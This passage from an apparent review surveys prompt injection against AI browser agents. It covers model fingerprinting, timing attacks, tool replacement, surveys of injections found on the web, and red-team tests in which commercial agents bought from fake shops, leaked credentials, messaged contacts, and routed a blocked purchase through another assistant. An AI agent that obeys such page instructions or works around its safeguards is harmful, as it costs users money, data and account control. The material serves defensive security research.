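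### Recognising the model behind the agent

Xu and colleagues' hidden texts mostly failed on a model they weren't trained for, so an operator with a text for each model would benefit from knowing which model is visiting.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a script on the page could identify the model behind a visiting agent. They recorded the clicks, scrolls, keypresses and pauses of 14 models on search tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, all in the same harness. Their classifier identified the model from a complete visit with an average F1 of 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The 96% in the paper's abstract is the score for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks.

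The models differed mainly in their timing. Random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed visits largely restored its performance. A classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on another, while training on both raised F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. An operator would need sample visits from each combination of model and harness, which anyone with access to the agents could collect.

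Short visits give the operator less to work with. F1 averaged 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after 50. A rough calculation shows what this could be worth. Let c be the share of visits in which the operator picks the right text, and take Xu and colleagues' success rates of about 98% for the right text and 18% for the wrong one:

> expected ASR = c × 98% + (1 − c) × 18%

With 14 equally common models and no way to tell them apart, c is 1/14 and the expected attack success rate is about 24%. With F1 as an estimate of c, the rate rises to 40% after ten events and 78% after a complete visit. These figures combine attack rates for old models with recognition scores for newer ones, so they indicate only that recognition could matter a great deal. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran no attacks and assumed the operator already knew the visitor was an agent.

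### A page that changes between reading and clicking

In the kettle order, suppose the agent reads a page offering the kettle at $32. The model takes ten seconds to confirm that this is below the $40 limit and choose the "Buy" button. Meanwhile, a script on the page raises the price to $48. The harness then clicks the button, although the model decided based on the old price.

The check-to-action gap is the time between when an agent reads a page and when it acts on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites where something changed during the gap. They counted a case as a failure if the agent acted on the outdated page.

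| What changed | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 5 | 7 of 10 in every case |
| Information | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, although the user's limit is $600 | 7 | All 10 in every case |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | 2 | All 10 in every case |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use resisted the layout changes because they select an element of the page. The other seven agents click a position on the screen, and something else may have moved there. Selecting an element doesn't protect against price changes, because the agent still clicks the right button.

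These results show that the weakness is common, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed in a real shop. The five live sites changed in ordinary ways, such as rotating adverts on eBay and Amazon, and nobody was attacking the agents. In two of the cases, an agent failed if it reported an out-of-date share or Bitcoin price, which few users would regard as serious harm. In the ticket case, the page after the click didn't display the new price, but many real checkouts show a total before payment, which gives the agent another chance to stop.

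Like the dishonest broker, a shop can more easily deny responsibility if it changes the page as well as the bill. It can then call the new price a routine update.

### Checking again before the click

Jiang and colleagues built a defence that monitors the page while the model computes its next action. Just before each action, it checks whether any element, text or layout has changed. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, then ran each case ten times. None of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt had made no difference.

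The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically takes to choose an action. It can't close the gap completely, because the page can still change between the check and the click. This remaining gap lasted about 0.13 seconds. If the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, an attacker who schedules one change has at best this chance of hitting it:

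> w / (b − a) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%

In practice, a change scheduled for 13 seconds after the agent read the page succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. Real delays probably varied more than the formula assumes. Both tests used scheduled changes, so they don't cover a page that responds to what the agent does.

False alarms may be the larger drawback. Many honest pages have rotating adverts or other changing content, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these can cause unnecessary pauses. They don't report how often this happens or how many tasks the protected agent finished, and an agent that cancels every click would also score 0% on their measure. The check also can't detect a price that changes only on the server. They suggest that browsers could let an agent attach a condition to a click, so that it goes through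 only if the relevant part of the page is unchanged.

### Tools that a page can replace

WebMCP, a draft web standard, would let a page offer AI agents tools they can call directly, such as a checkout function. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, point out that every script on the page shares the same list of tools. A compromised advertising script could therefore remove the shop's checkout tool or replace it with its own. In their tests, such attacks succeeded in all 20 attempts, but in none of the 20 when each tool required a credential held only by the script that registered it.

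That defense protects an honest shop from its suppliers. It doesn't protect users if the shop itself is dishonest, because the shop's own script would have the credential for the checkout tool and could replace the tool whenever the operator liked.

Lee and colleagues also hid instructions in tool descriptions, which led the agent to send data to the attacker in 69 of 80 attempts. Adding a second model that screened the descriptions but could not call tools reduced the number of successful attempts to zero. But an attacker who knew the second model's prompt and could see which attempts worked got 15 of 16 texts past it by moving the instruction into the tool's name, usually after one rewrite.

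Removing a hostile tool doesn't remove its effects on the agent. In one test, a tool on the first page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs without a defence and in 70% when the browser deleted the tool as the agent moved to the next page. The instruction remained in the agent's history. A hostile page could likewise give an instruction and return to normal before the agent carries it out.

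All these results come from a JavaScript imitation of the browser features that the standard would require. The attacker was a third-party script rather than the site's owner, so the tests are only indirect evidence that an owner could swap tools during a visit.

### What an auditor or a later visitor sees

If the kettle shop sends its hostile page only to agents, a user who opens the same address in an ordinary browser will find nothing wrong. An auditor who uses an agent could still get a clean page if the server recognises the auditor's network or targets a different model. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue the point about models but did not test it. If the change is timed, an auditor who checks an hour later may find the original price restored, even when using the targeted model on a network the server doesn't recognise.

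Repeated visits help only if they resemble those of the victims. Suppose the operator attacks a random share s of agent visits, and an auditor makes n visits that the server can't distinguish from them. The chance of seeing the hostile page at least once is

> 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the operator attacks 5% of visits, an auditor who makes 20 visits has a 64% chance of finding the malicious page. If the operator attacks only 1%, that chance falls to 18%, and the auditor would need about 300 visits to raise it to 95%. An auditor using an ordinary browser will never find the page if the shop targets only agents, regardless of the number of visits. Crawls of the live web have the same limitation, so their counts of hostile pages can miss cloaked ones.

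Zychlinski suggests crawlers that imitate the visitors an attacker targets, and decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site asks for something it shouldn't. Neither can recover the page that a particular user's agent received earlier. The agent's harness would have to save a copy of that page, which someone could then compare with the version other visitors get.

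## Measurements of what site owners already put in their pages

Most of the experiments so far used pages that researchers had built or altered, so they show what a site operator could do. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied what operators actually do by searching 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) for text that gives orders to AI systems.

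Almost all the pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 phrases, many of them ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches in the archive. More than half were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. After two reviewers checked the matches, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

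The researchers then searched for the same phrases in Censys and Shodan, two services that index servers connected to the internet. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additional examples help show what such text looks like, but not how common it is, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched.

### Who wrote the text

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl injections by who had put them on the page.

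| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors, for example in job adverts or product listings | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators account for 80.6% of the injections but 63% of the hosts. Operators who use such text often repeat it across the whole site, with an average of 54 injections per host. The 179 hosts are about one in 139,000 of those searched. The researchers could not tell from the outside whether someone was the owner or a contractor or intruder with the same access.

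More than half of the operators' injections (5,408) were in HTTP headers, lines of information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as genuine, since these phrases have no ordinary use there. But a harness that gives the model a page's HTML, accessibility tree, screenshot or extracted text leaves out the headers, so these injections would probably never reach a web agent that uses one. Header injections are better suited to crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk.

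Across all three sources, 54 wording templates account for 95% of the injections. One template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. One unusual header appears on almost the same number of hosts (1,017), so a single operator or software package may be responsible for that half.

### What the text asks for

The next table covers all 15,387 injections, including those from users and outside contributors. One injection can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

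| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Reply with random numbers or endless repetition |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this text or reuse personal details |
| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply, so that the site can recognise an AI system |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task, for no evident purpose |
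| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, or cite this page as the authority |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it seems to be a defence against companies that copy websites' content. The hosts with disruptive text and those with data-protection text overlap heavily. Since there are only 2,042 hosts in all, the number with both must be at least

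> 1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617

At least 87% of the hosts that try to disrupt AI systems also object to the reuse of their data, though the widespread header probably accounts for much of this overlap. If an agent obeys text meant to disrupt it, its user gets a useless answer, but the operator gains nothing at that user's expense.

The injections that could harm users more directly are the 1,521 that manipulate reputations, the 13 that seek data, and 157 disruptive ones that contain commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Together they make up at most 11% of the collection, although some of the 2,632 with no clear aim could belong with them. None of the paper's categories is for purchases or payments. Most operators who address AI systems in this way are therefore not attacking the systems' users.

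Such text is more common on shopping sites like the kettle shop. Rates were generally low among the 10,000 most popular domains, but shopping sites, job boards, web hosts and phone companies had elevated rates even among fairly popular domains. Banks and airlines had lower rates.

### How long the text stays

Khodayari and colleagues checked how old the injections were by looking up earlier versions of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites.

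| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already contained an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (66%) |

These percentages don't mean that two-thirds of all injections last a year. The researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so they never saw one that an operator had added in March and removed in April. A sample taken on one date over-represents long-lived text, because

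> texts present on a given date = new texts per day × average number of days each one stays

Suppose operators add ten texts a day that stay online for a week, and one text a day that stays for two years. On any given date, 70 of the short-lived texts and 730 of the long-lived ones are online. The short-lived texts are 91% of what the operators write but only 9% of what the crawl finds. The crawl would therefore miss most operators who cheat agents for a few days and then restore the page.

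The archive also shows that people add such text to established pages. Of the 8,620 pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 2,948 had no injection in that copy. These additions are the survey's closest example of maintenance-time edits, although few were hostile, judging by the aims of the injections in the whole collection.

The injections looked less stable in the months after October. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared. Some had been in job adverts that had expired or in forms that had changed. This check left out headers, which an operator can set once and forget, so it may be a better guide to how quickly the text inside pages changes.

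### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They took 100 different injection texts and the pages that contained them, presented each page in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarise it. They checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
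| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed (GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini) | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Models followed injected instructions most often when they received the page as plain text, at a rate of 3.9% across all models and 8.0% for the small ones, compared with 1.1% for HTML. HTML shows when a passage is in a comment or an invisible element, but in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. A fifth of the HTML runs also failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, which accounts for part of the difference. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

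The rates may understate how often the model follows text that reaches it. Software that extracts a page's words normally drops headers and comments, so if some of the 100 texts were in those places, the model could not have followed them in the plain-text runs.

The 0.6% is an estimate of how well today's mostly careless injections work on two closed models, one of them recent. It does not show that attacks rarely work outside the laboratory, and it is not comparable with the 97.5% that Xu and colleagues measured. Xu and colleagues trained their texts on the target's responses, while most of the live texts seem to be single sentences that nobody refined. A demand for random numbers also conflicts openly with the request for a summary, whereas a different product name fits easily into a shopping task. The models in the summarisation test had no tools, so obeying meant only writing something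 odd. An operator who tested the wording first could expect a higher success rate.

### What the search could not find

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that try to replace the model's task outright, and report that 99% of the injections they found do this. They suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. But the search would not have matched a fake original price, a pre-ticked warranty, or text that politely recommends a more expensive kettle. It also missed most text in other languages and any instruction inside a picture, so they describe their counts as a lower bound.

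Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites whose operators ask crawlers to stay away. Those operators may include some of the ones most opposed to AI systems. It saves what the server sends without running the page's scripts, so it misses text that a script adds later. It also doesn't add items to a basket and go to the checkout, where a dishonest shop might prefer to place its edit. An operator who uses cloaking can give the crawler a clean copy of any page.

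In February 2026, Microsoft found a practice that these searches would largely miss. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some companies had added an instruction to remember them as a trusted source or recommend them in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. Free tools generate the buttons, so an operator needs no technical skill.

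When the prompts work, their effect outlasts the visit. If the kettle shop's button worked, the user's assistant might suggest the shop again when asked for a toaster a month later. Microsoft reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. It did not measure how many users' assistants had stored the message. Still, these companies were trying to influence their visitors' assistants for profit, so they resemble the dishonest shop owner more closely than most of the operators in the Common Crawl data do.

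### Pranks, experiments and fraud

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It first searched for phrases typical of injections, then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage, and finally had people check the results. Most of the injections fell into four harmless or commercial groups: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of the site's business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One operator tried to lure AI systems to a page that sends endless text.

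Google found a small number of texts intended to obtain data and several commands for the AI system to delete the user's files. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the authors were individuals running experiments or playing pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that is a short period, and Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few cases or hundreds.

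Researchers ran some of the experiments. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a personal website that served one of three texts at random, hidden in tiny white type, for 11 days in April 2026. Each text was a request for visiting agents to contact a logging page and give their name. The log recorded 59 requests, 11 of them from setting up and testing the experiment. A crawler that visited during those days would have found a real injection on a site whose owner meant no harm.

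Security companies tend to describe similar findings in more alarming terms. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect such pages, wrote in March 2026 that attackers were actively using injections as weapons. In its data, 28.6% of the injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to make unauthorised transactions. Destructive commands make up only about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The two collections differ in their pages and definitions, and Palo Alto Networks doesn't say how many pages its percentages represent, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

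The most elaborate example from Palo Alto Networks is a clearly fraudulent page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. The user of such a checker would be an advertising platform rather than a shopper. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad checker. Another example, a site posing as a well-known betting platform, contained text telling AI systems that it was the only official site.

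Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, also from April 2026, presents ten sites found by the security company Forcepoint. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but several look like jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away. One contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another an instruction to repeat the word "cows". A third contains instructions to provide a secret key but not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

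Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools, but people could also have copied a popular joke from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found no sign of coordination in their much larger collection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

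### Text that asks an agent to pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by Zscaler, another security company, gives better evidence of an organised operation. It examines a site that posed as the documentation for a Python software library. The page was full of search terms to attract agents looking for programming help. It used hidden text and structured data (a machine-readable description meant for search engines) to tell them that buying a $3 developer licence would fix an error. The page accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and generated a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment.

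The same page offered the fake key to human visitors. Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linking to a similar site. Judging by the repositories' names, the other sites target agents doing tasks such as booking restaurants, applying for visas or looking for images. One of them, a page selling running shoes, had appeared in Palo Alto Networks' report four months earlier. The reports overlap elsewhere too, so adding up their cases would count some sites twice.

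The table lists the requests for payment in the three companies' reports. The last column is an inference from the details they give.

| Site | What the text asks the agent to do | Reported by | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software documentation | Buy a $3 licence | Zscaler | Fraud |
| Running-shoe page | Buy a pair of shoes for $45 at once | Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | Fraud, given the link to the same GitHub account |
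| Site with a payment request in an invisible comment | Send $5,000 by PayPal | Palo Alto Networks, Sewani | Unclear, possibly a prank |
| Two sites with requests in their metadata, one of them offering 3D models | Donate through a payment link | Palo Alto Networks for one, Sewani for the other | Money for the site, without the user's consent |
| Page for an AI service | Subscribe the user to the paid plan | Palo Alto Networks | Unclear, possibly an overeager sales text |

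Sewani considers the $5,000 request ready to use in an attack, because it gives an exact amount, a link and each step of the payment. But most users would notice a payment that large, and the link openly uses the name of one of the two sites where the text appears. A fraudster would have good reason to ask for less, as the operator of the fake documentation did.

None of these operators had an established shop with regular customers. The fake documentation and the shoe page are closer to the throwaway scam site in the break-even calculation. The reports describe no case of a trusted shop changing its pages to make agents pay more.

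Zscaler tested the licence page on its own agent, which could browse and make simulated payments with no spending limit. The agent paid with 4 of the 26 models tested: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This is a much higher share than in the summarisation test by Khodayari and colleagues, perhaps because a licence fee is a plausible step in a programming task. Zscaler doesn't report how often it ran each model, so the results don't show how reliably the other 22 would refuse.

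A second site that Zscaler examined imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for AI systems to rank it first. No model classified the fake as legitimate when given the real site for comparison. GPT-5.4 did so when given other web pages but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake.

No report names a user who lost money. Zscaler's report documents no loss from the two campaigns, although OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written summary of that report in a database of AI incidents, states that they caused financial losses. Zscaler found that the licence scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the one requested on the page, and suspects that the owner had used the wallet in earlier attacks. Card payments leave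 no public record that a researcher could check.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none, because a $3 charge during a programming job is easy to overlook. Charges that small can also keep such a site going. In the break-even calculation, the throwaway site had an expected loss of $2 a day (a 20% chance of discovery times $10). If 4 in 26 visiting agents pay $3, the operator earns about 46 cents per visit on average, so five visits a day would cover that loss. The costs are invented, and few agents in real use can spend money without a limit or the user's approval, so the site would probably need many more visits than that.

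## Security tests of commercial browser agents and the harm to users

Zscaler tested the fake licence page on an agent it had built. Other researchers have set up hostile pages to test products that people use. In these tests, users could lose money, private data or control of their accounts, or get a wrong answer.

The harm can stay on the hostile site or spread beyond it. A shop that overcharges an agent for a kettle does its damage on its own site, but if it can also get the agent to act in the user's email or on another shop's site, the user may lose far more than the price of the kettle.

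How far the harm can spread depends largely on where the browser runs. OpenAI's earlier agents used a browser on a remote machine, while Atlas, launched in October 2025, put the agent into the user's own browser, according to Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that in agent mode, the agent clicks and types there "just as you would". It may therefore have access to accounts the user is already logged in to.

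### Money

In a 2025 test described in *Scamlexity*, researchers at Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, used a website-building tool to create a fake Walmart store from a single prompt. They then told Perplexity's Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch there. Comet added the watch to the cart, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking for confirmation, although the site had many signs that it wasn't Walmart's.

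This didn't happen every time. Comet refused in some runs and asked the user to finish the checkout in others. Guardio doesn't report how many runs ended each way.

Shops like this exist outside the laboratory. Malwarebytes' *We found 120 fake Walmart stores trying to steal your credit card* (2026) describes a group of them, designed for people shopping on their phones. An agent looking for a bargain could presumably land on one too.

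Comet could hand over the card because it had access to the browser's autofill data. Atlas's agent mode could not use autofill data or saved passwords, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in Futurism's *Agent Grift*. That rule would have kept the saved card from Guardio's shop, but it doesn't protect users on sites where their account has a card on file.

Zenity, an AI security company, tested Atlas with such an account and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp contacts*, the researchers got Atlas to add a delivery address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, so the researchers had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so without needing any injected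 text itself.

The safeguard apparently applied when Atlas made a purchase itself, but not when it sent a chat message that led another system to make one. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, had little basis for refusing the request, because it came from the customer's own account. The attack in Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* started with a comment planted on the social network X, so the attacker controlled neither Amazon nor Rufus. A dishonest shop could carry out such an attack more easily by building its own assistant that accepts orders from agents without further checks, provided the customer's card is on file.

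Guardio's test used an old scam with no injected instructions. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, from May 2026, examines this kind of threat more broadly. It lists 20 attacks, some aimed at language models and others originally designed to fool people, and implements 18 of them. Ten older web threats could return, often in a stronger form, when an agent does the browsing. The researchers also tried 14 of the 20 attacks on four models from several companies and found that the attacks worked across models.

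*WAAA* treats the agent as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on an attacker's behalf. The agent can't tell the steps of its task from the steps of the scam. In Guardio's shop they were the same steps, since entering a card number is part of any purchase.

### Private data

The same-origin policy also applies within a single page. An origin is the protocol, domain and port in a web address, so it roughly corresponds to one website. A page can display another site in a frame, as shops do with adverts or payment forms, but the page's scripts can't read the frame's contents.

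In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether seven products respect this separation (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built pages on two domains, each naming different animals that a fictional Alice liked. An agent had read across the boundary if it was asked about one page and also named an animal from a frame belonging to the other domain. The table shows what each agent did at least once.

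| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Read another site's tab | Read a password shown as dots | Typed into a page for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | No | After permission to switch modes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
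| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

To steal another site's data, an attacker must get the agent to read the data and then must receive it. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack, the hostile page contains a frame from another site and an injected instruction. When the user asks for a summary, the agent includes the framed content, then types the summary into a form on the hostile page, which sends it to the attacker.

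This worked on Atlas in agent mode, as did the reverse, in which a hostile frame took content from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found no working injection for Claude for Chrome, Gemini or Comet, though they weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one. All three had the access needed for the theft, so their protection depended on resisting the injection. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete, end-to-end injection attack, and the researchers themselves call the injection simplified.

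A shop's owner would gain little by framing a bank's page, because many sensitive sites block framing and browsers limit the use of login cookies in frames. The owner would do better to send the agent to a site where the user is already logged in. A malicious advertiser could gain more from a frame, since the page around the advert may contain the customer's order.

LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated this approach on six agents, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a hostile page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. After solving it, the agent was told to open another page and copy some text. That page redirected it to the user's work account on GitHub, where it copied login credentials for other computers from a harmless test file and sent them to the attacker. All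 six agents treated these steps as part of the game.

The security consultancy Trail of Bits obtained similar leaks from several unnamed browsers. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent fetched a page from a service where the user was logged in, took the user's name from it and sent the name to an outside server. This worked because the browser attached the user's login cookies to the agent's requests. In another attack, the agent searched for nearby restaurants and sent the attacker the city that appeared most often. Because the search results were personalised, they revealed the user's location without the agent opening any private account page.

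The private data an agent exposes can also include live video and sound from the user's room. In *Mind the Web*, the browser extension Do Browser was asked to summarise a page and joined the attacker's video call with the camera and microphone on. Its reasoning was that joining the call would improve the summary. The attack required the user to have already given Google Meet access to both devices, a permission the extension inherited. As in the study's other attacks, the hostile text was in a visitor's comment on City-Explorer, a travel site the researchers had built.

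### Control of accounts

In Zenity's other demonstration, the attacker did control the page. A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden instructions on the linked page led Atlas to open the user's WhatsApp session and message every contact. Zenity calls the technique intent collision because it combines hostile instructions with the user's real request.

The messages invited each contact to sign up for the newsletter too. If a contact had a similar agent sign up for them, the attack could continue from that contact's account. The attack did not break WhatsApp's encryption, because Atlas used the account as its owner would.

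In *Mind the Web*, Do Browser used a Twitter test account to post a confession of theft. OpenAI's Operator did less damage, posting an embarrassing comment on City-Explorer, where the user was logged in, so the harm stayed on that site. The user had asked for a summary but had also said they were going for coffee and wanted the agent to handle everything. Without such wording, Operator was much more likely to ask before posting. People who delegate a task so that they can leave may therefore get less protection.

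Operator was less likely to warn the user or ask for confirmation when the hostile text was worded as a recommendation rather than an order. This is a problem for a user of the kettle shop, where recommendations are a normal part of the page.

An attacker can also switch the user to a different account instead of taking over the user's own. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarize a hostile page, and the agent opened a login link embedded in it. The link silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The attacker could then see anything the user entered, such as a delivery address or private notes.

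Claude for Chrome presents a different risk because it can run JavaScript on any page. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test, it used this ability to alter a page on instructions from a frame on another domain, although they had to confirm the action. It refused the simple page instructions that Atlas followed, but on their website for users they particularly caution against Claude for Chrome because a successful injection could do more through it than through the other agents.

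### Correct information

Some hostile text changes only the agent's answer. Operator once summarised New York City instead of the European cities on the page, after reading a note that described the page's real content as a layout test. It went to the BBC's site for information after reading another note that the page was out of date. Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon, and to recommend a company that doesn't exist.

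The Gagarin document also contained instructions for the agent to describe it as a text about butterflies, so a user who asked what the source was about would have received a second false answer. Opening the document would have exposed the attack, but people use these agents partly to avoid opening sources themselves.

An agent can also repeat a site's false information later, without any injected instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats, and in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests they sometimes combined facts from different sites. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that an agent might recognise a fake bank site during a visit, then give the user that site's phone number weeks later because it no longer connects the number with the warning. Similarly, the kettle shop could publish a false safety warning about a competitor's kettle, and the agent might repeat it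 when the user was shopping elsewhere.

Shortly after Atlas launched, LayerX found a way to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, according to Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025). This can influence later answers more directly, but it requires a flaw in the product.

### What the agents could use, and what companies fixed

| Tested by | Product and date | What the agent could use | Result | Company's response |
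|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Web* | Do Browser, 2025 | The user's browser, logins and camera permission | Joined a video call, exposed a password, posted on Twitter | None reported |
| *Mind the Web* | Operator, 2025 | A remote browser with logins supplied by the user | Posted a comment, gave a false summary | None reported |
| *Mind the Web* | Browser Use, 2025 | A new browser on the user's computer, and local files | Sent a local file to the attacker | Acknowledged the need for several layers of protection |
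| Guardio | Comet, 2025 | Saved address and card | Bought from a fake shop in some runs | None reported |
| Trail of Bits | Unnamed browsers, published January 2026 | The user's logins | Leaked data, switched accounts, gave false answers | Declined coordinated disclosure |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Atlas, January–February 2026 | Framed content and the user's logins | Passed one site's content to another | OpenAI declined the report |
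| LayerX, as reported by Mascellino | Six agents, published June 2026 | The user's GitHub account | Copied login credentials | Fixed in Atlas; see below for the others |
| Zenity Labs | Atlas, published August 2026 | The user's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts | Messaged all contacts, placed an order through Rufus | OpenAI reports updates |

According to LayerX, Anthropic tried to fix the puzzle attack but its patch failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The makers of the other three browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, didn't respond.

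SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the attacks on Atlas and Claude that Zenity found were still unpatched months after it had informed OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, however, says it strengthened Atlas earlier in 2026 and extended the same protections to the browsing features in its newer ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true if the updates blocked some versions of the attacks but not others.

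Nobody can settle this by repeating the test, because OpenAI scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August, days after Zenity's presentation, as it moved to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and browsing in its desktop app. By then, Operator had also become part of a different product. Even during Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, an update let Gemini type into pages, which changed their results for Chrome.

A change of product doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. By March 2026 Guardio had led Comet into another phishing scam, this time by exploiting the agent's tendency to explain its reasoning. The attack took less than four minutes, according to the title of NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam in Under Four Minutes*. The result shows that a determined attacker could still succeed, but not how often.

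### Why a demonstration is not a rate

Even an unreliable attack will probably work at least once if a researcher keeps trying. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a researcher who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting a successful run to present, but a user who visits the page once faces a 5% risk. Guardio is at least open about this difference, because it reports the runs in which Comet refused.

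Some of the "No" entries in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results may be wrong. They tried again at least three times when an agent didn't do what they asked, but an agent that does something in one run out of five has a 41% chance of never doing it in four attempts.

Only *Mind the Web* gives attack success rates, and they cover less than its abstract suggests. Its 80–100% figure comes from tests of Browser Use with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, and not from Operator or Do Browser. The researchers also reworded some of the harder attacks to suit the model, which a site operator could do as well. Wu and colleagues complain in *Harness Matters* that findings about web agents are often tied to the particular agents tested.

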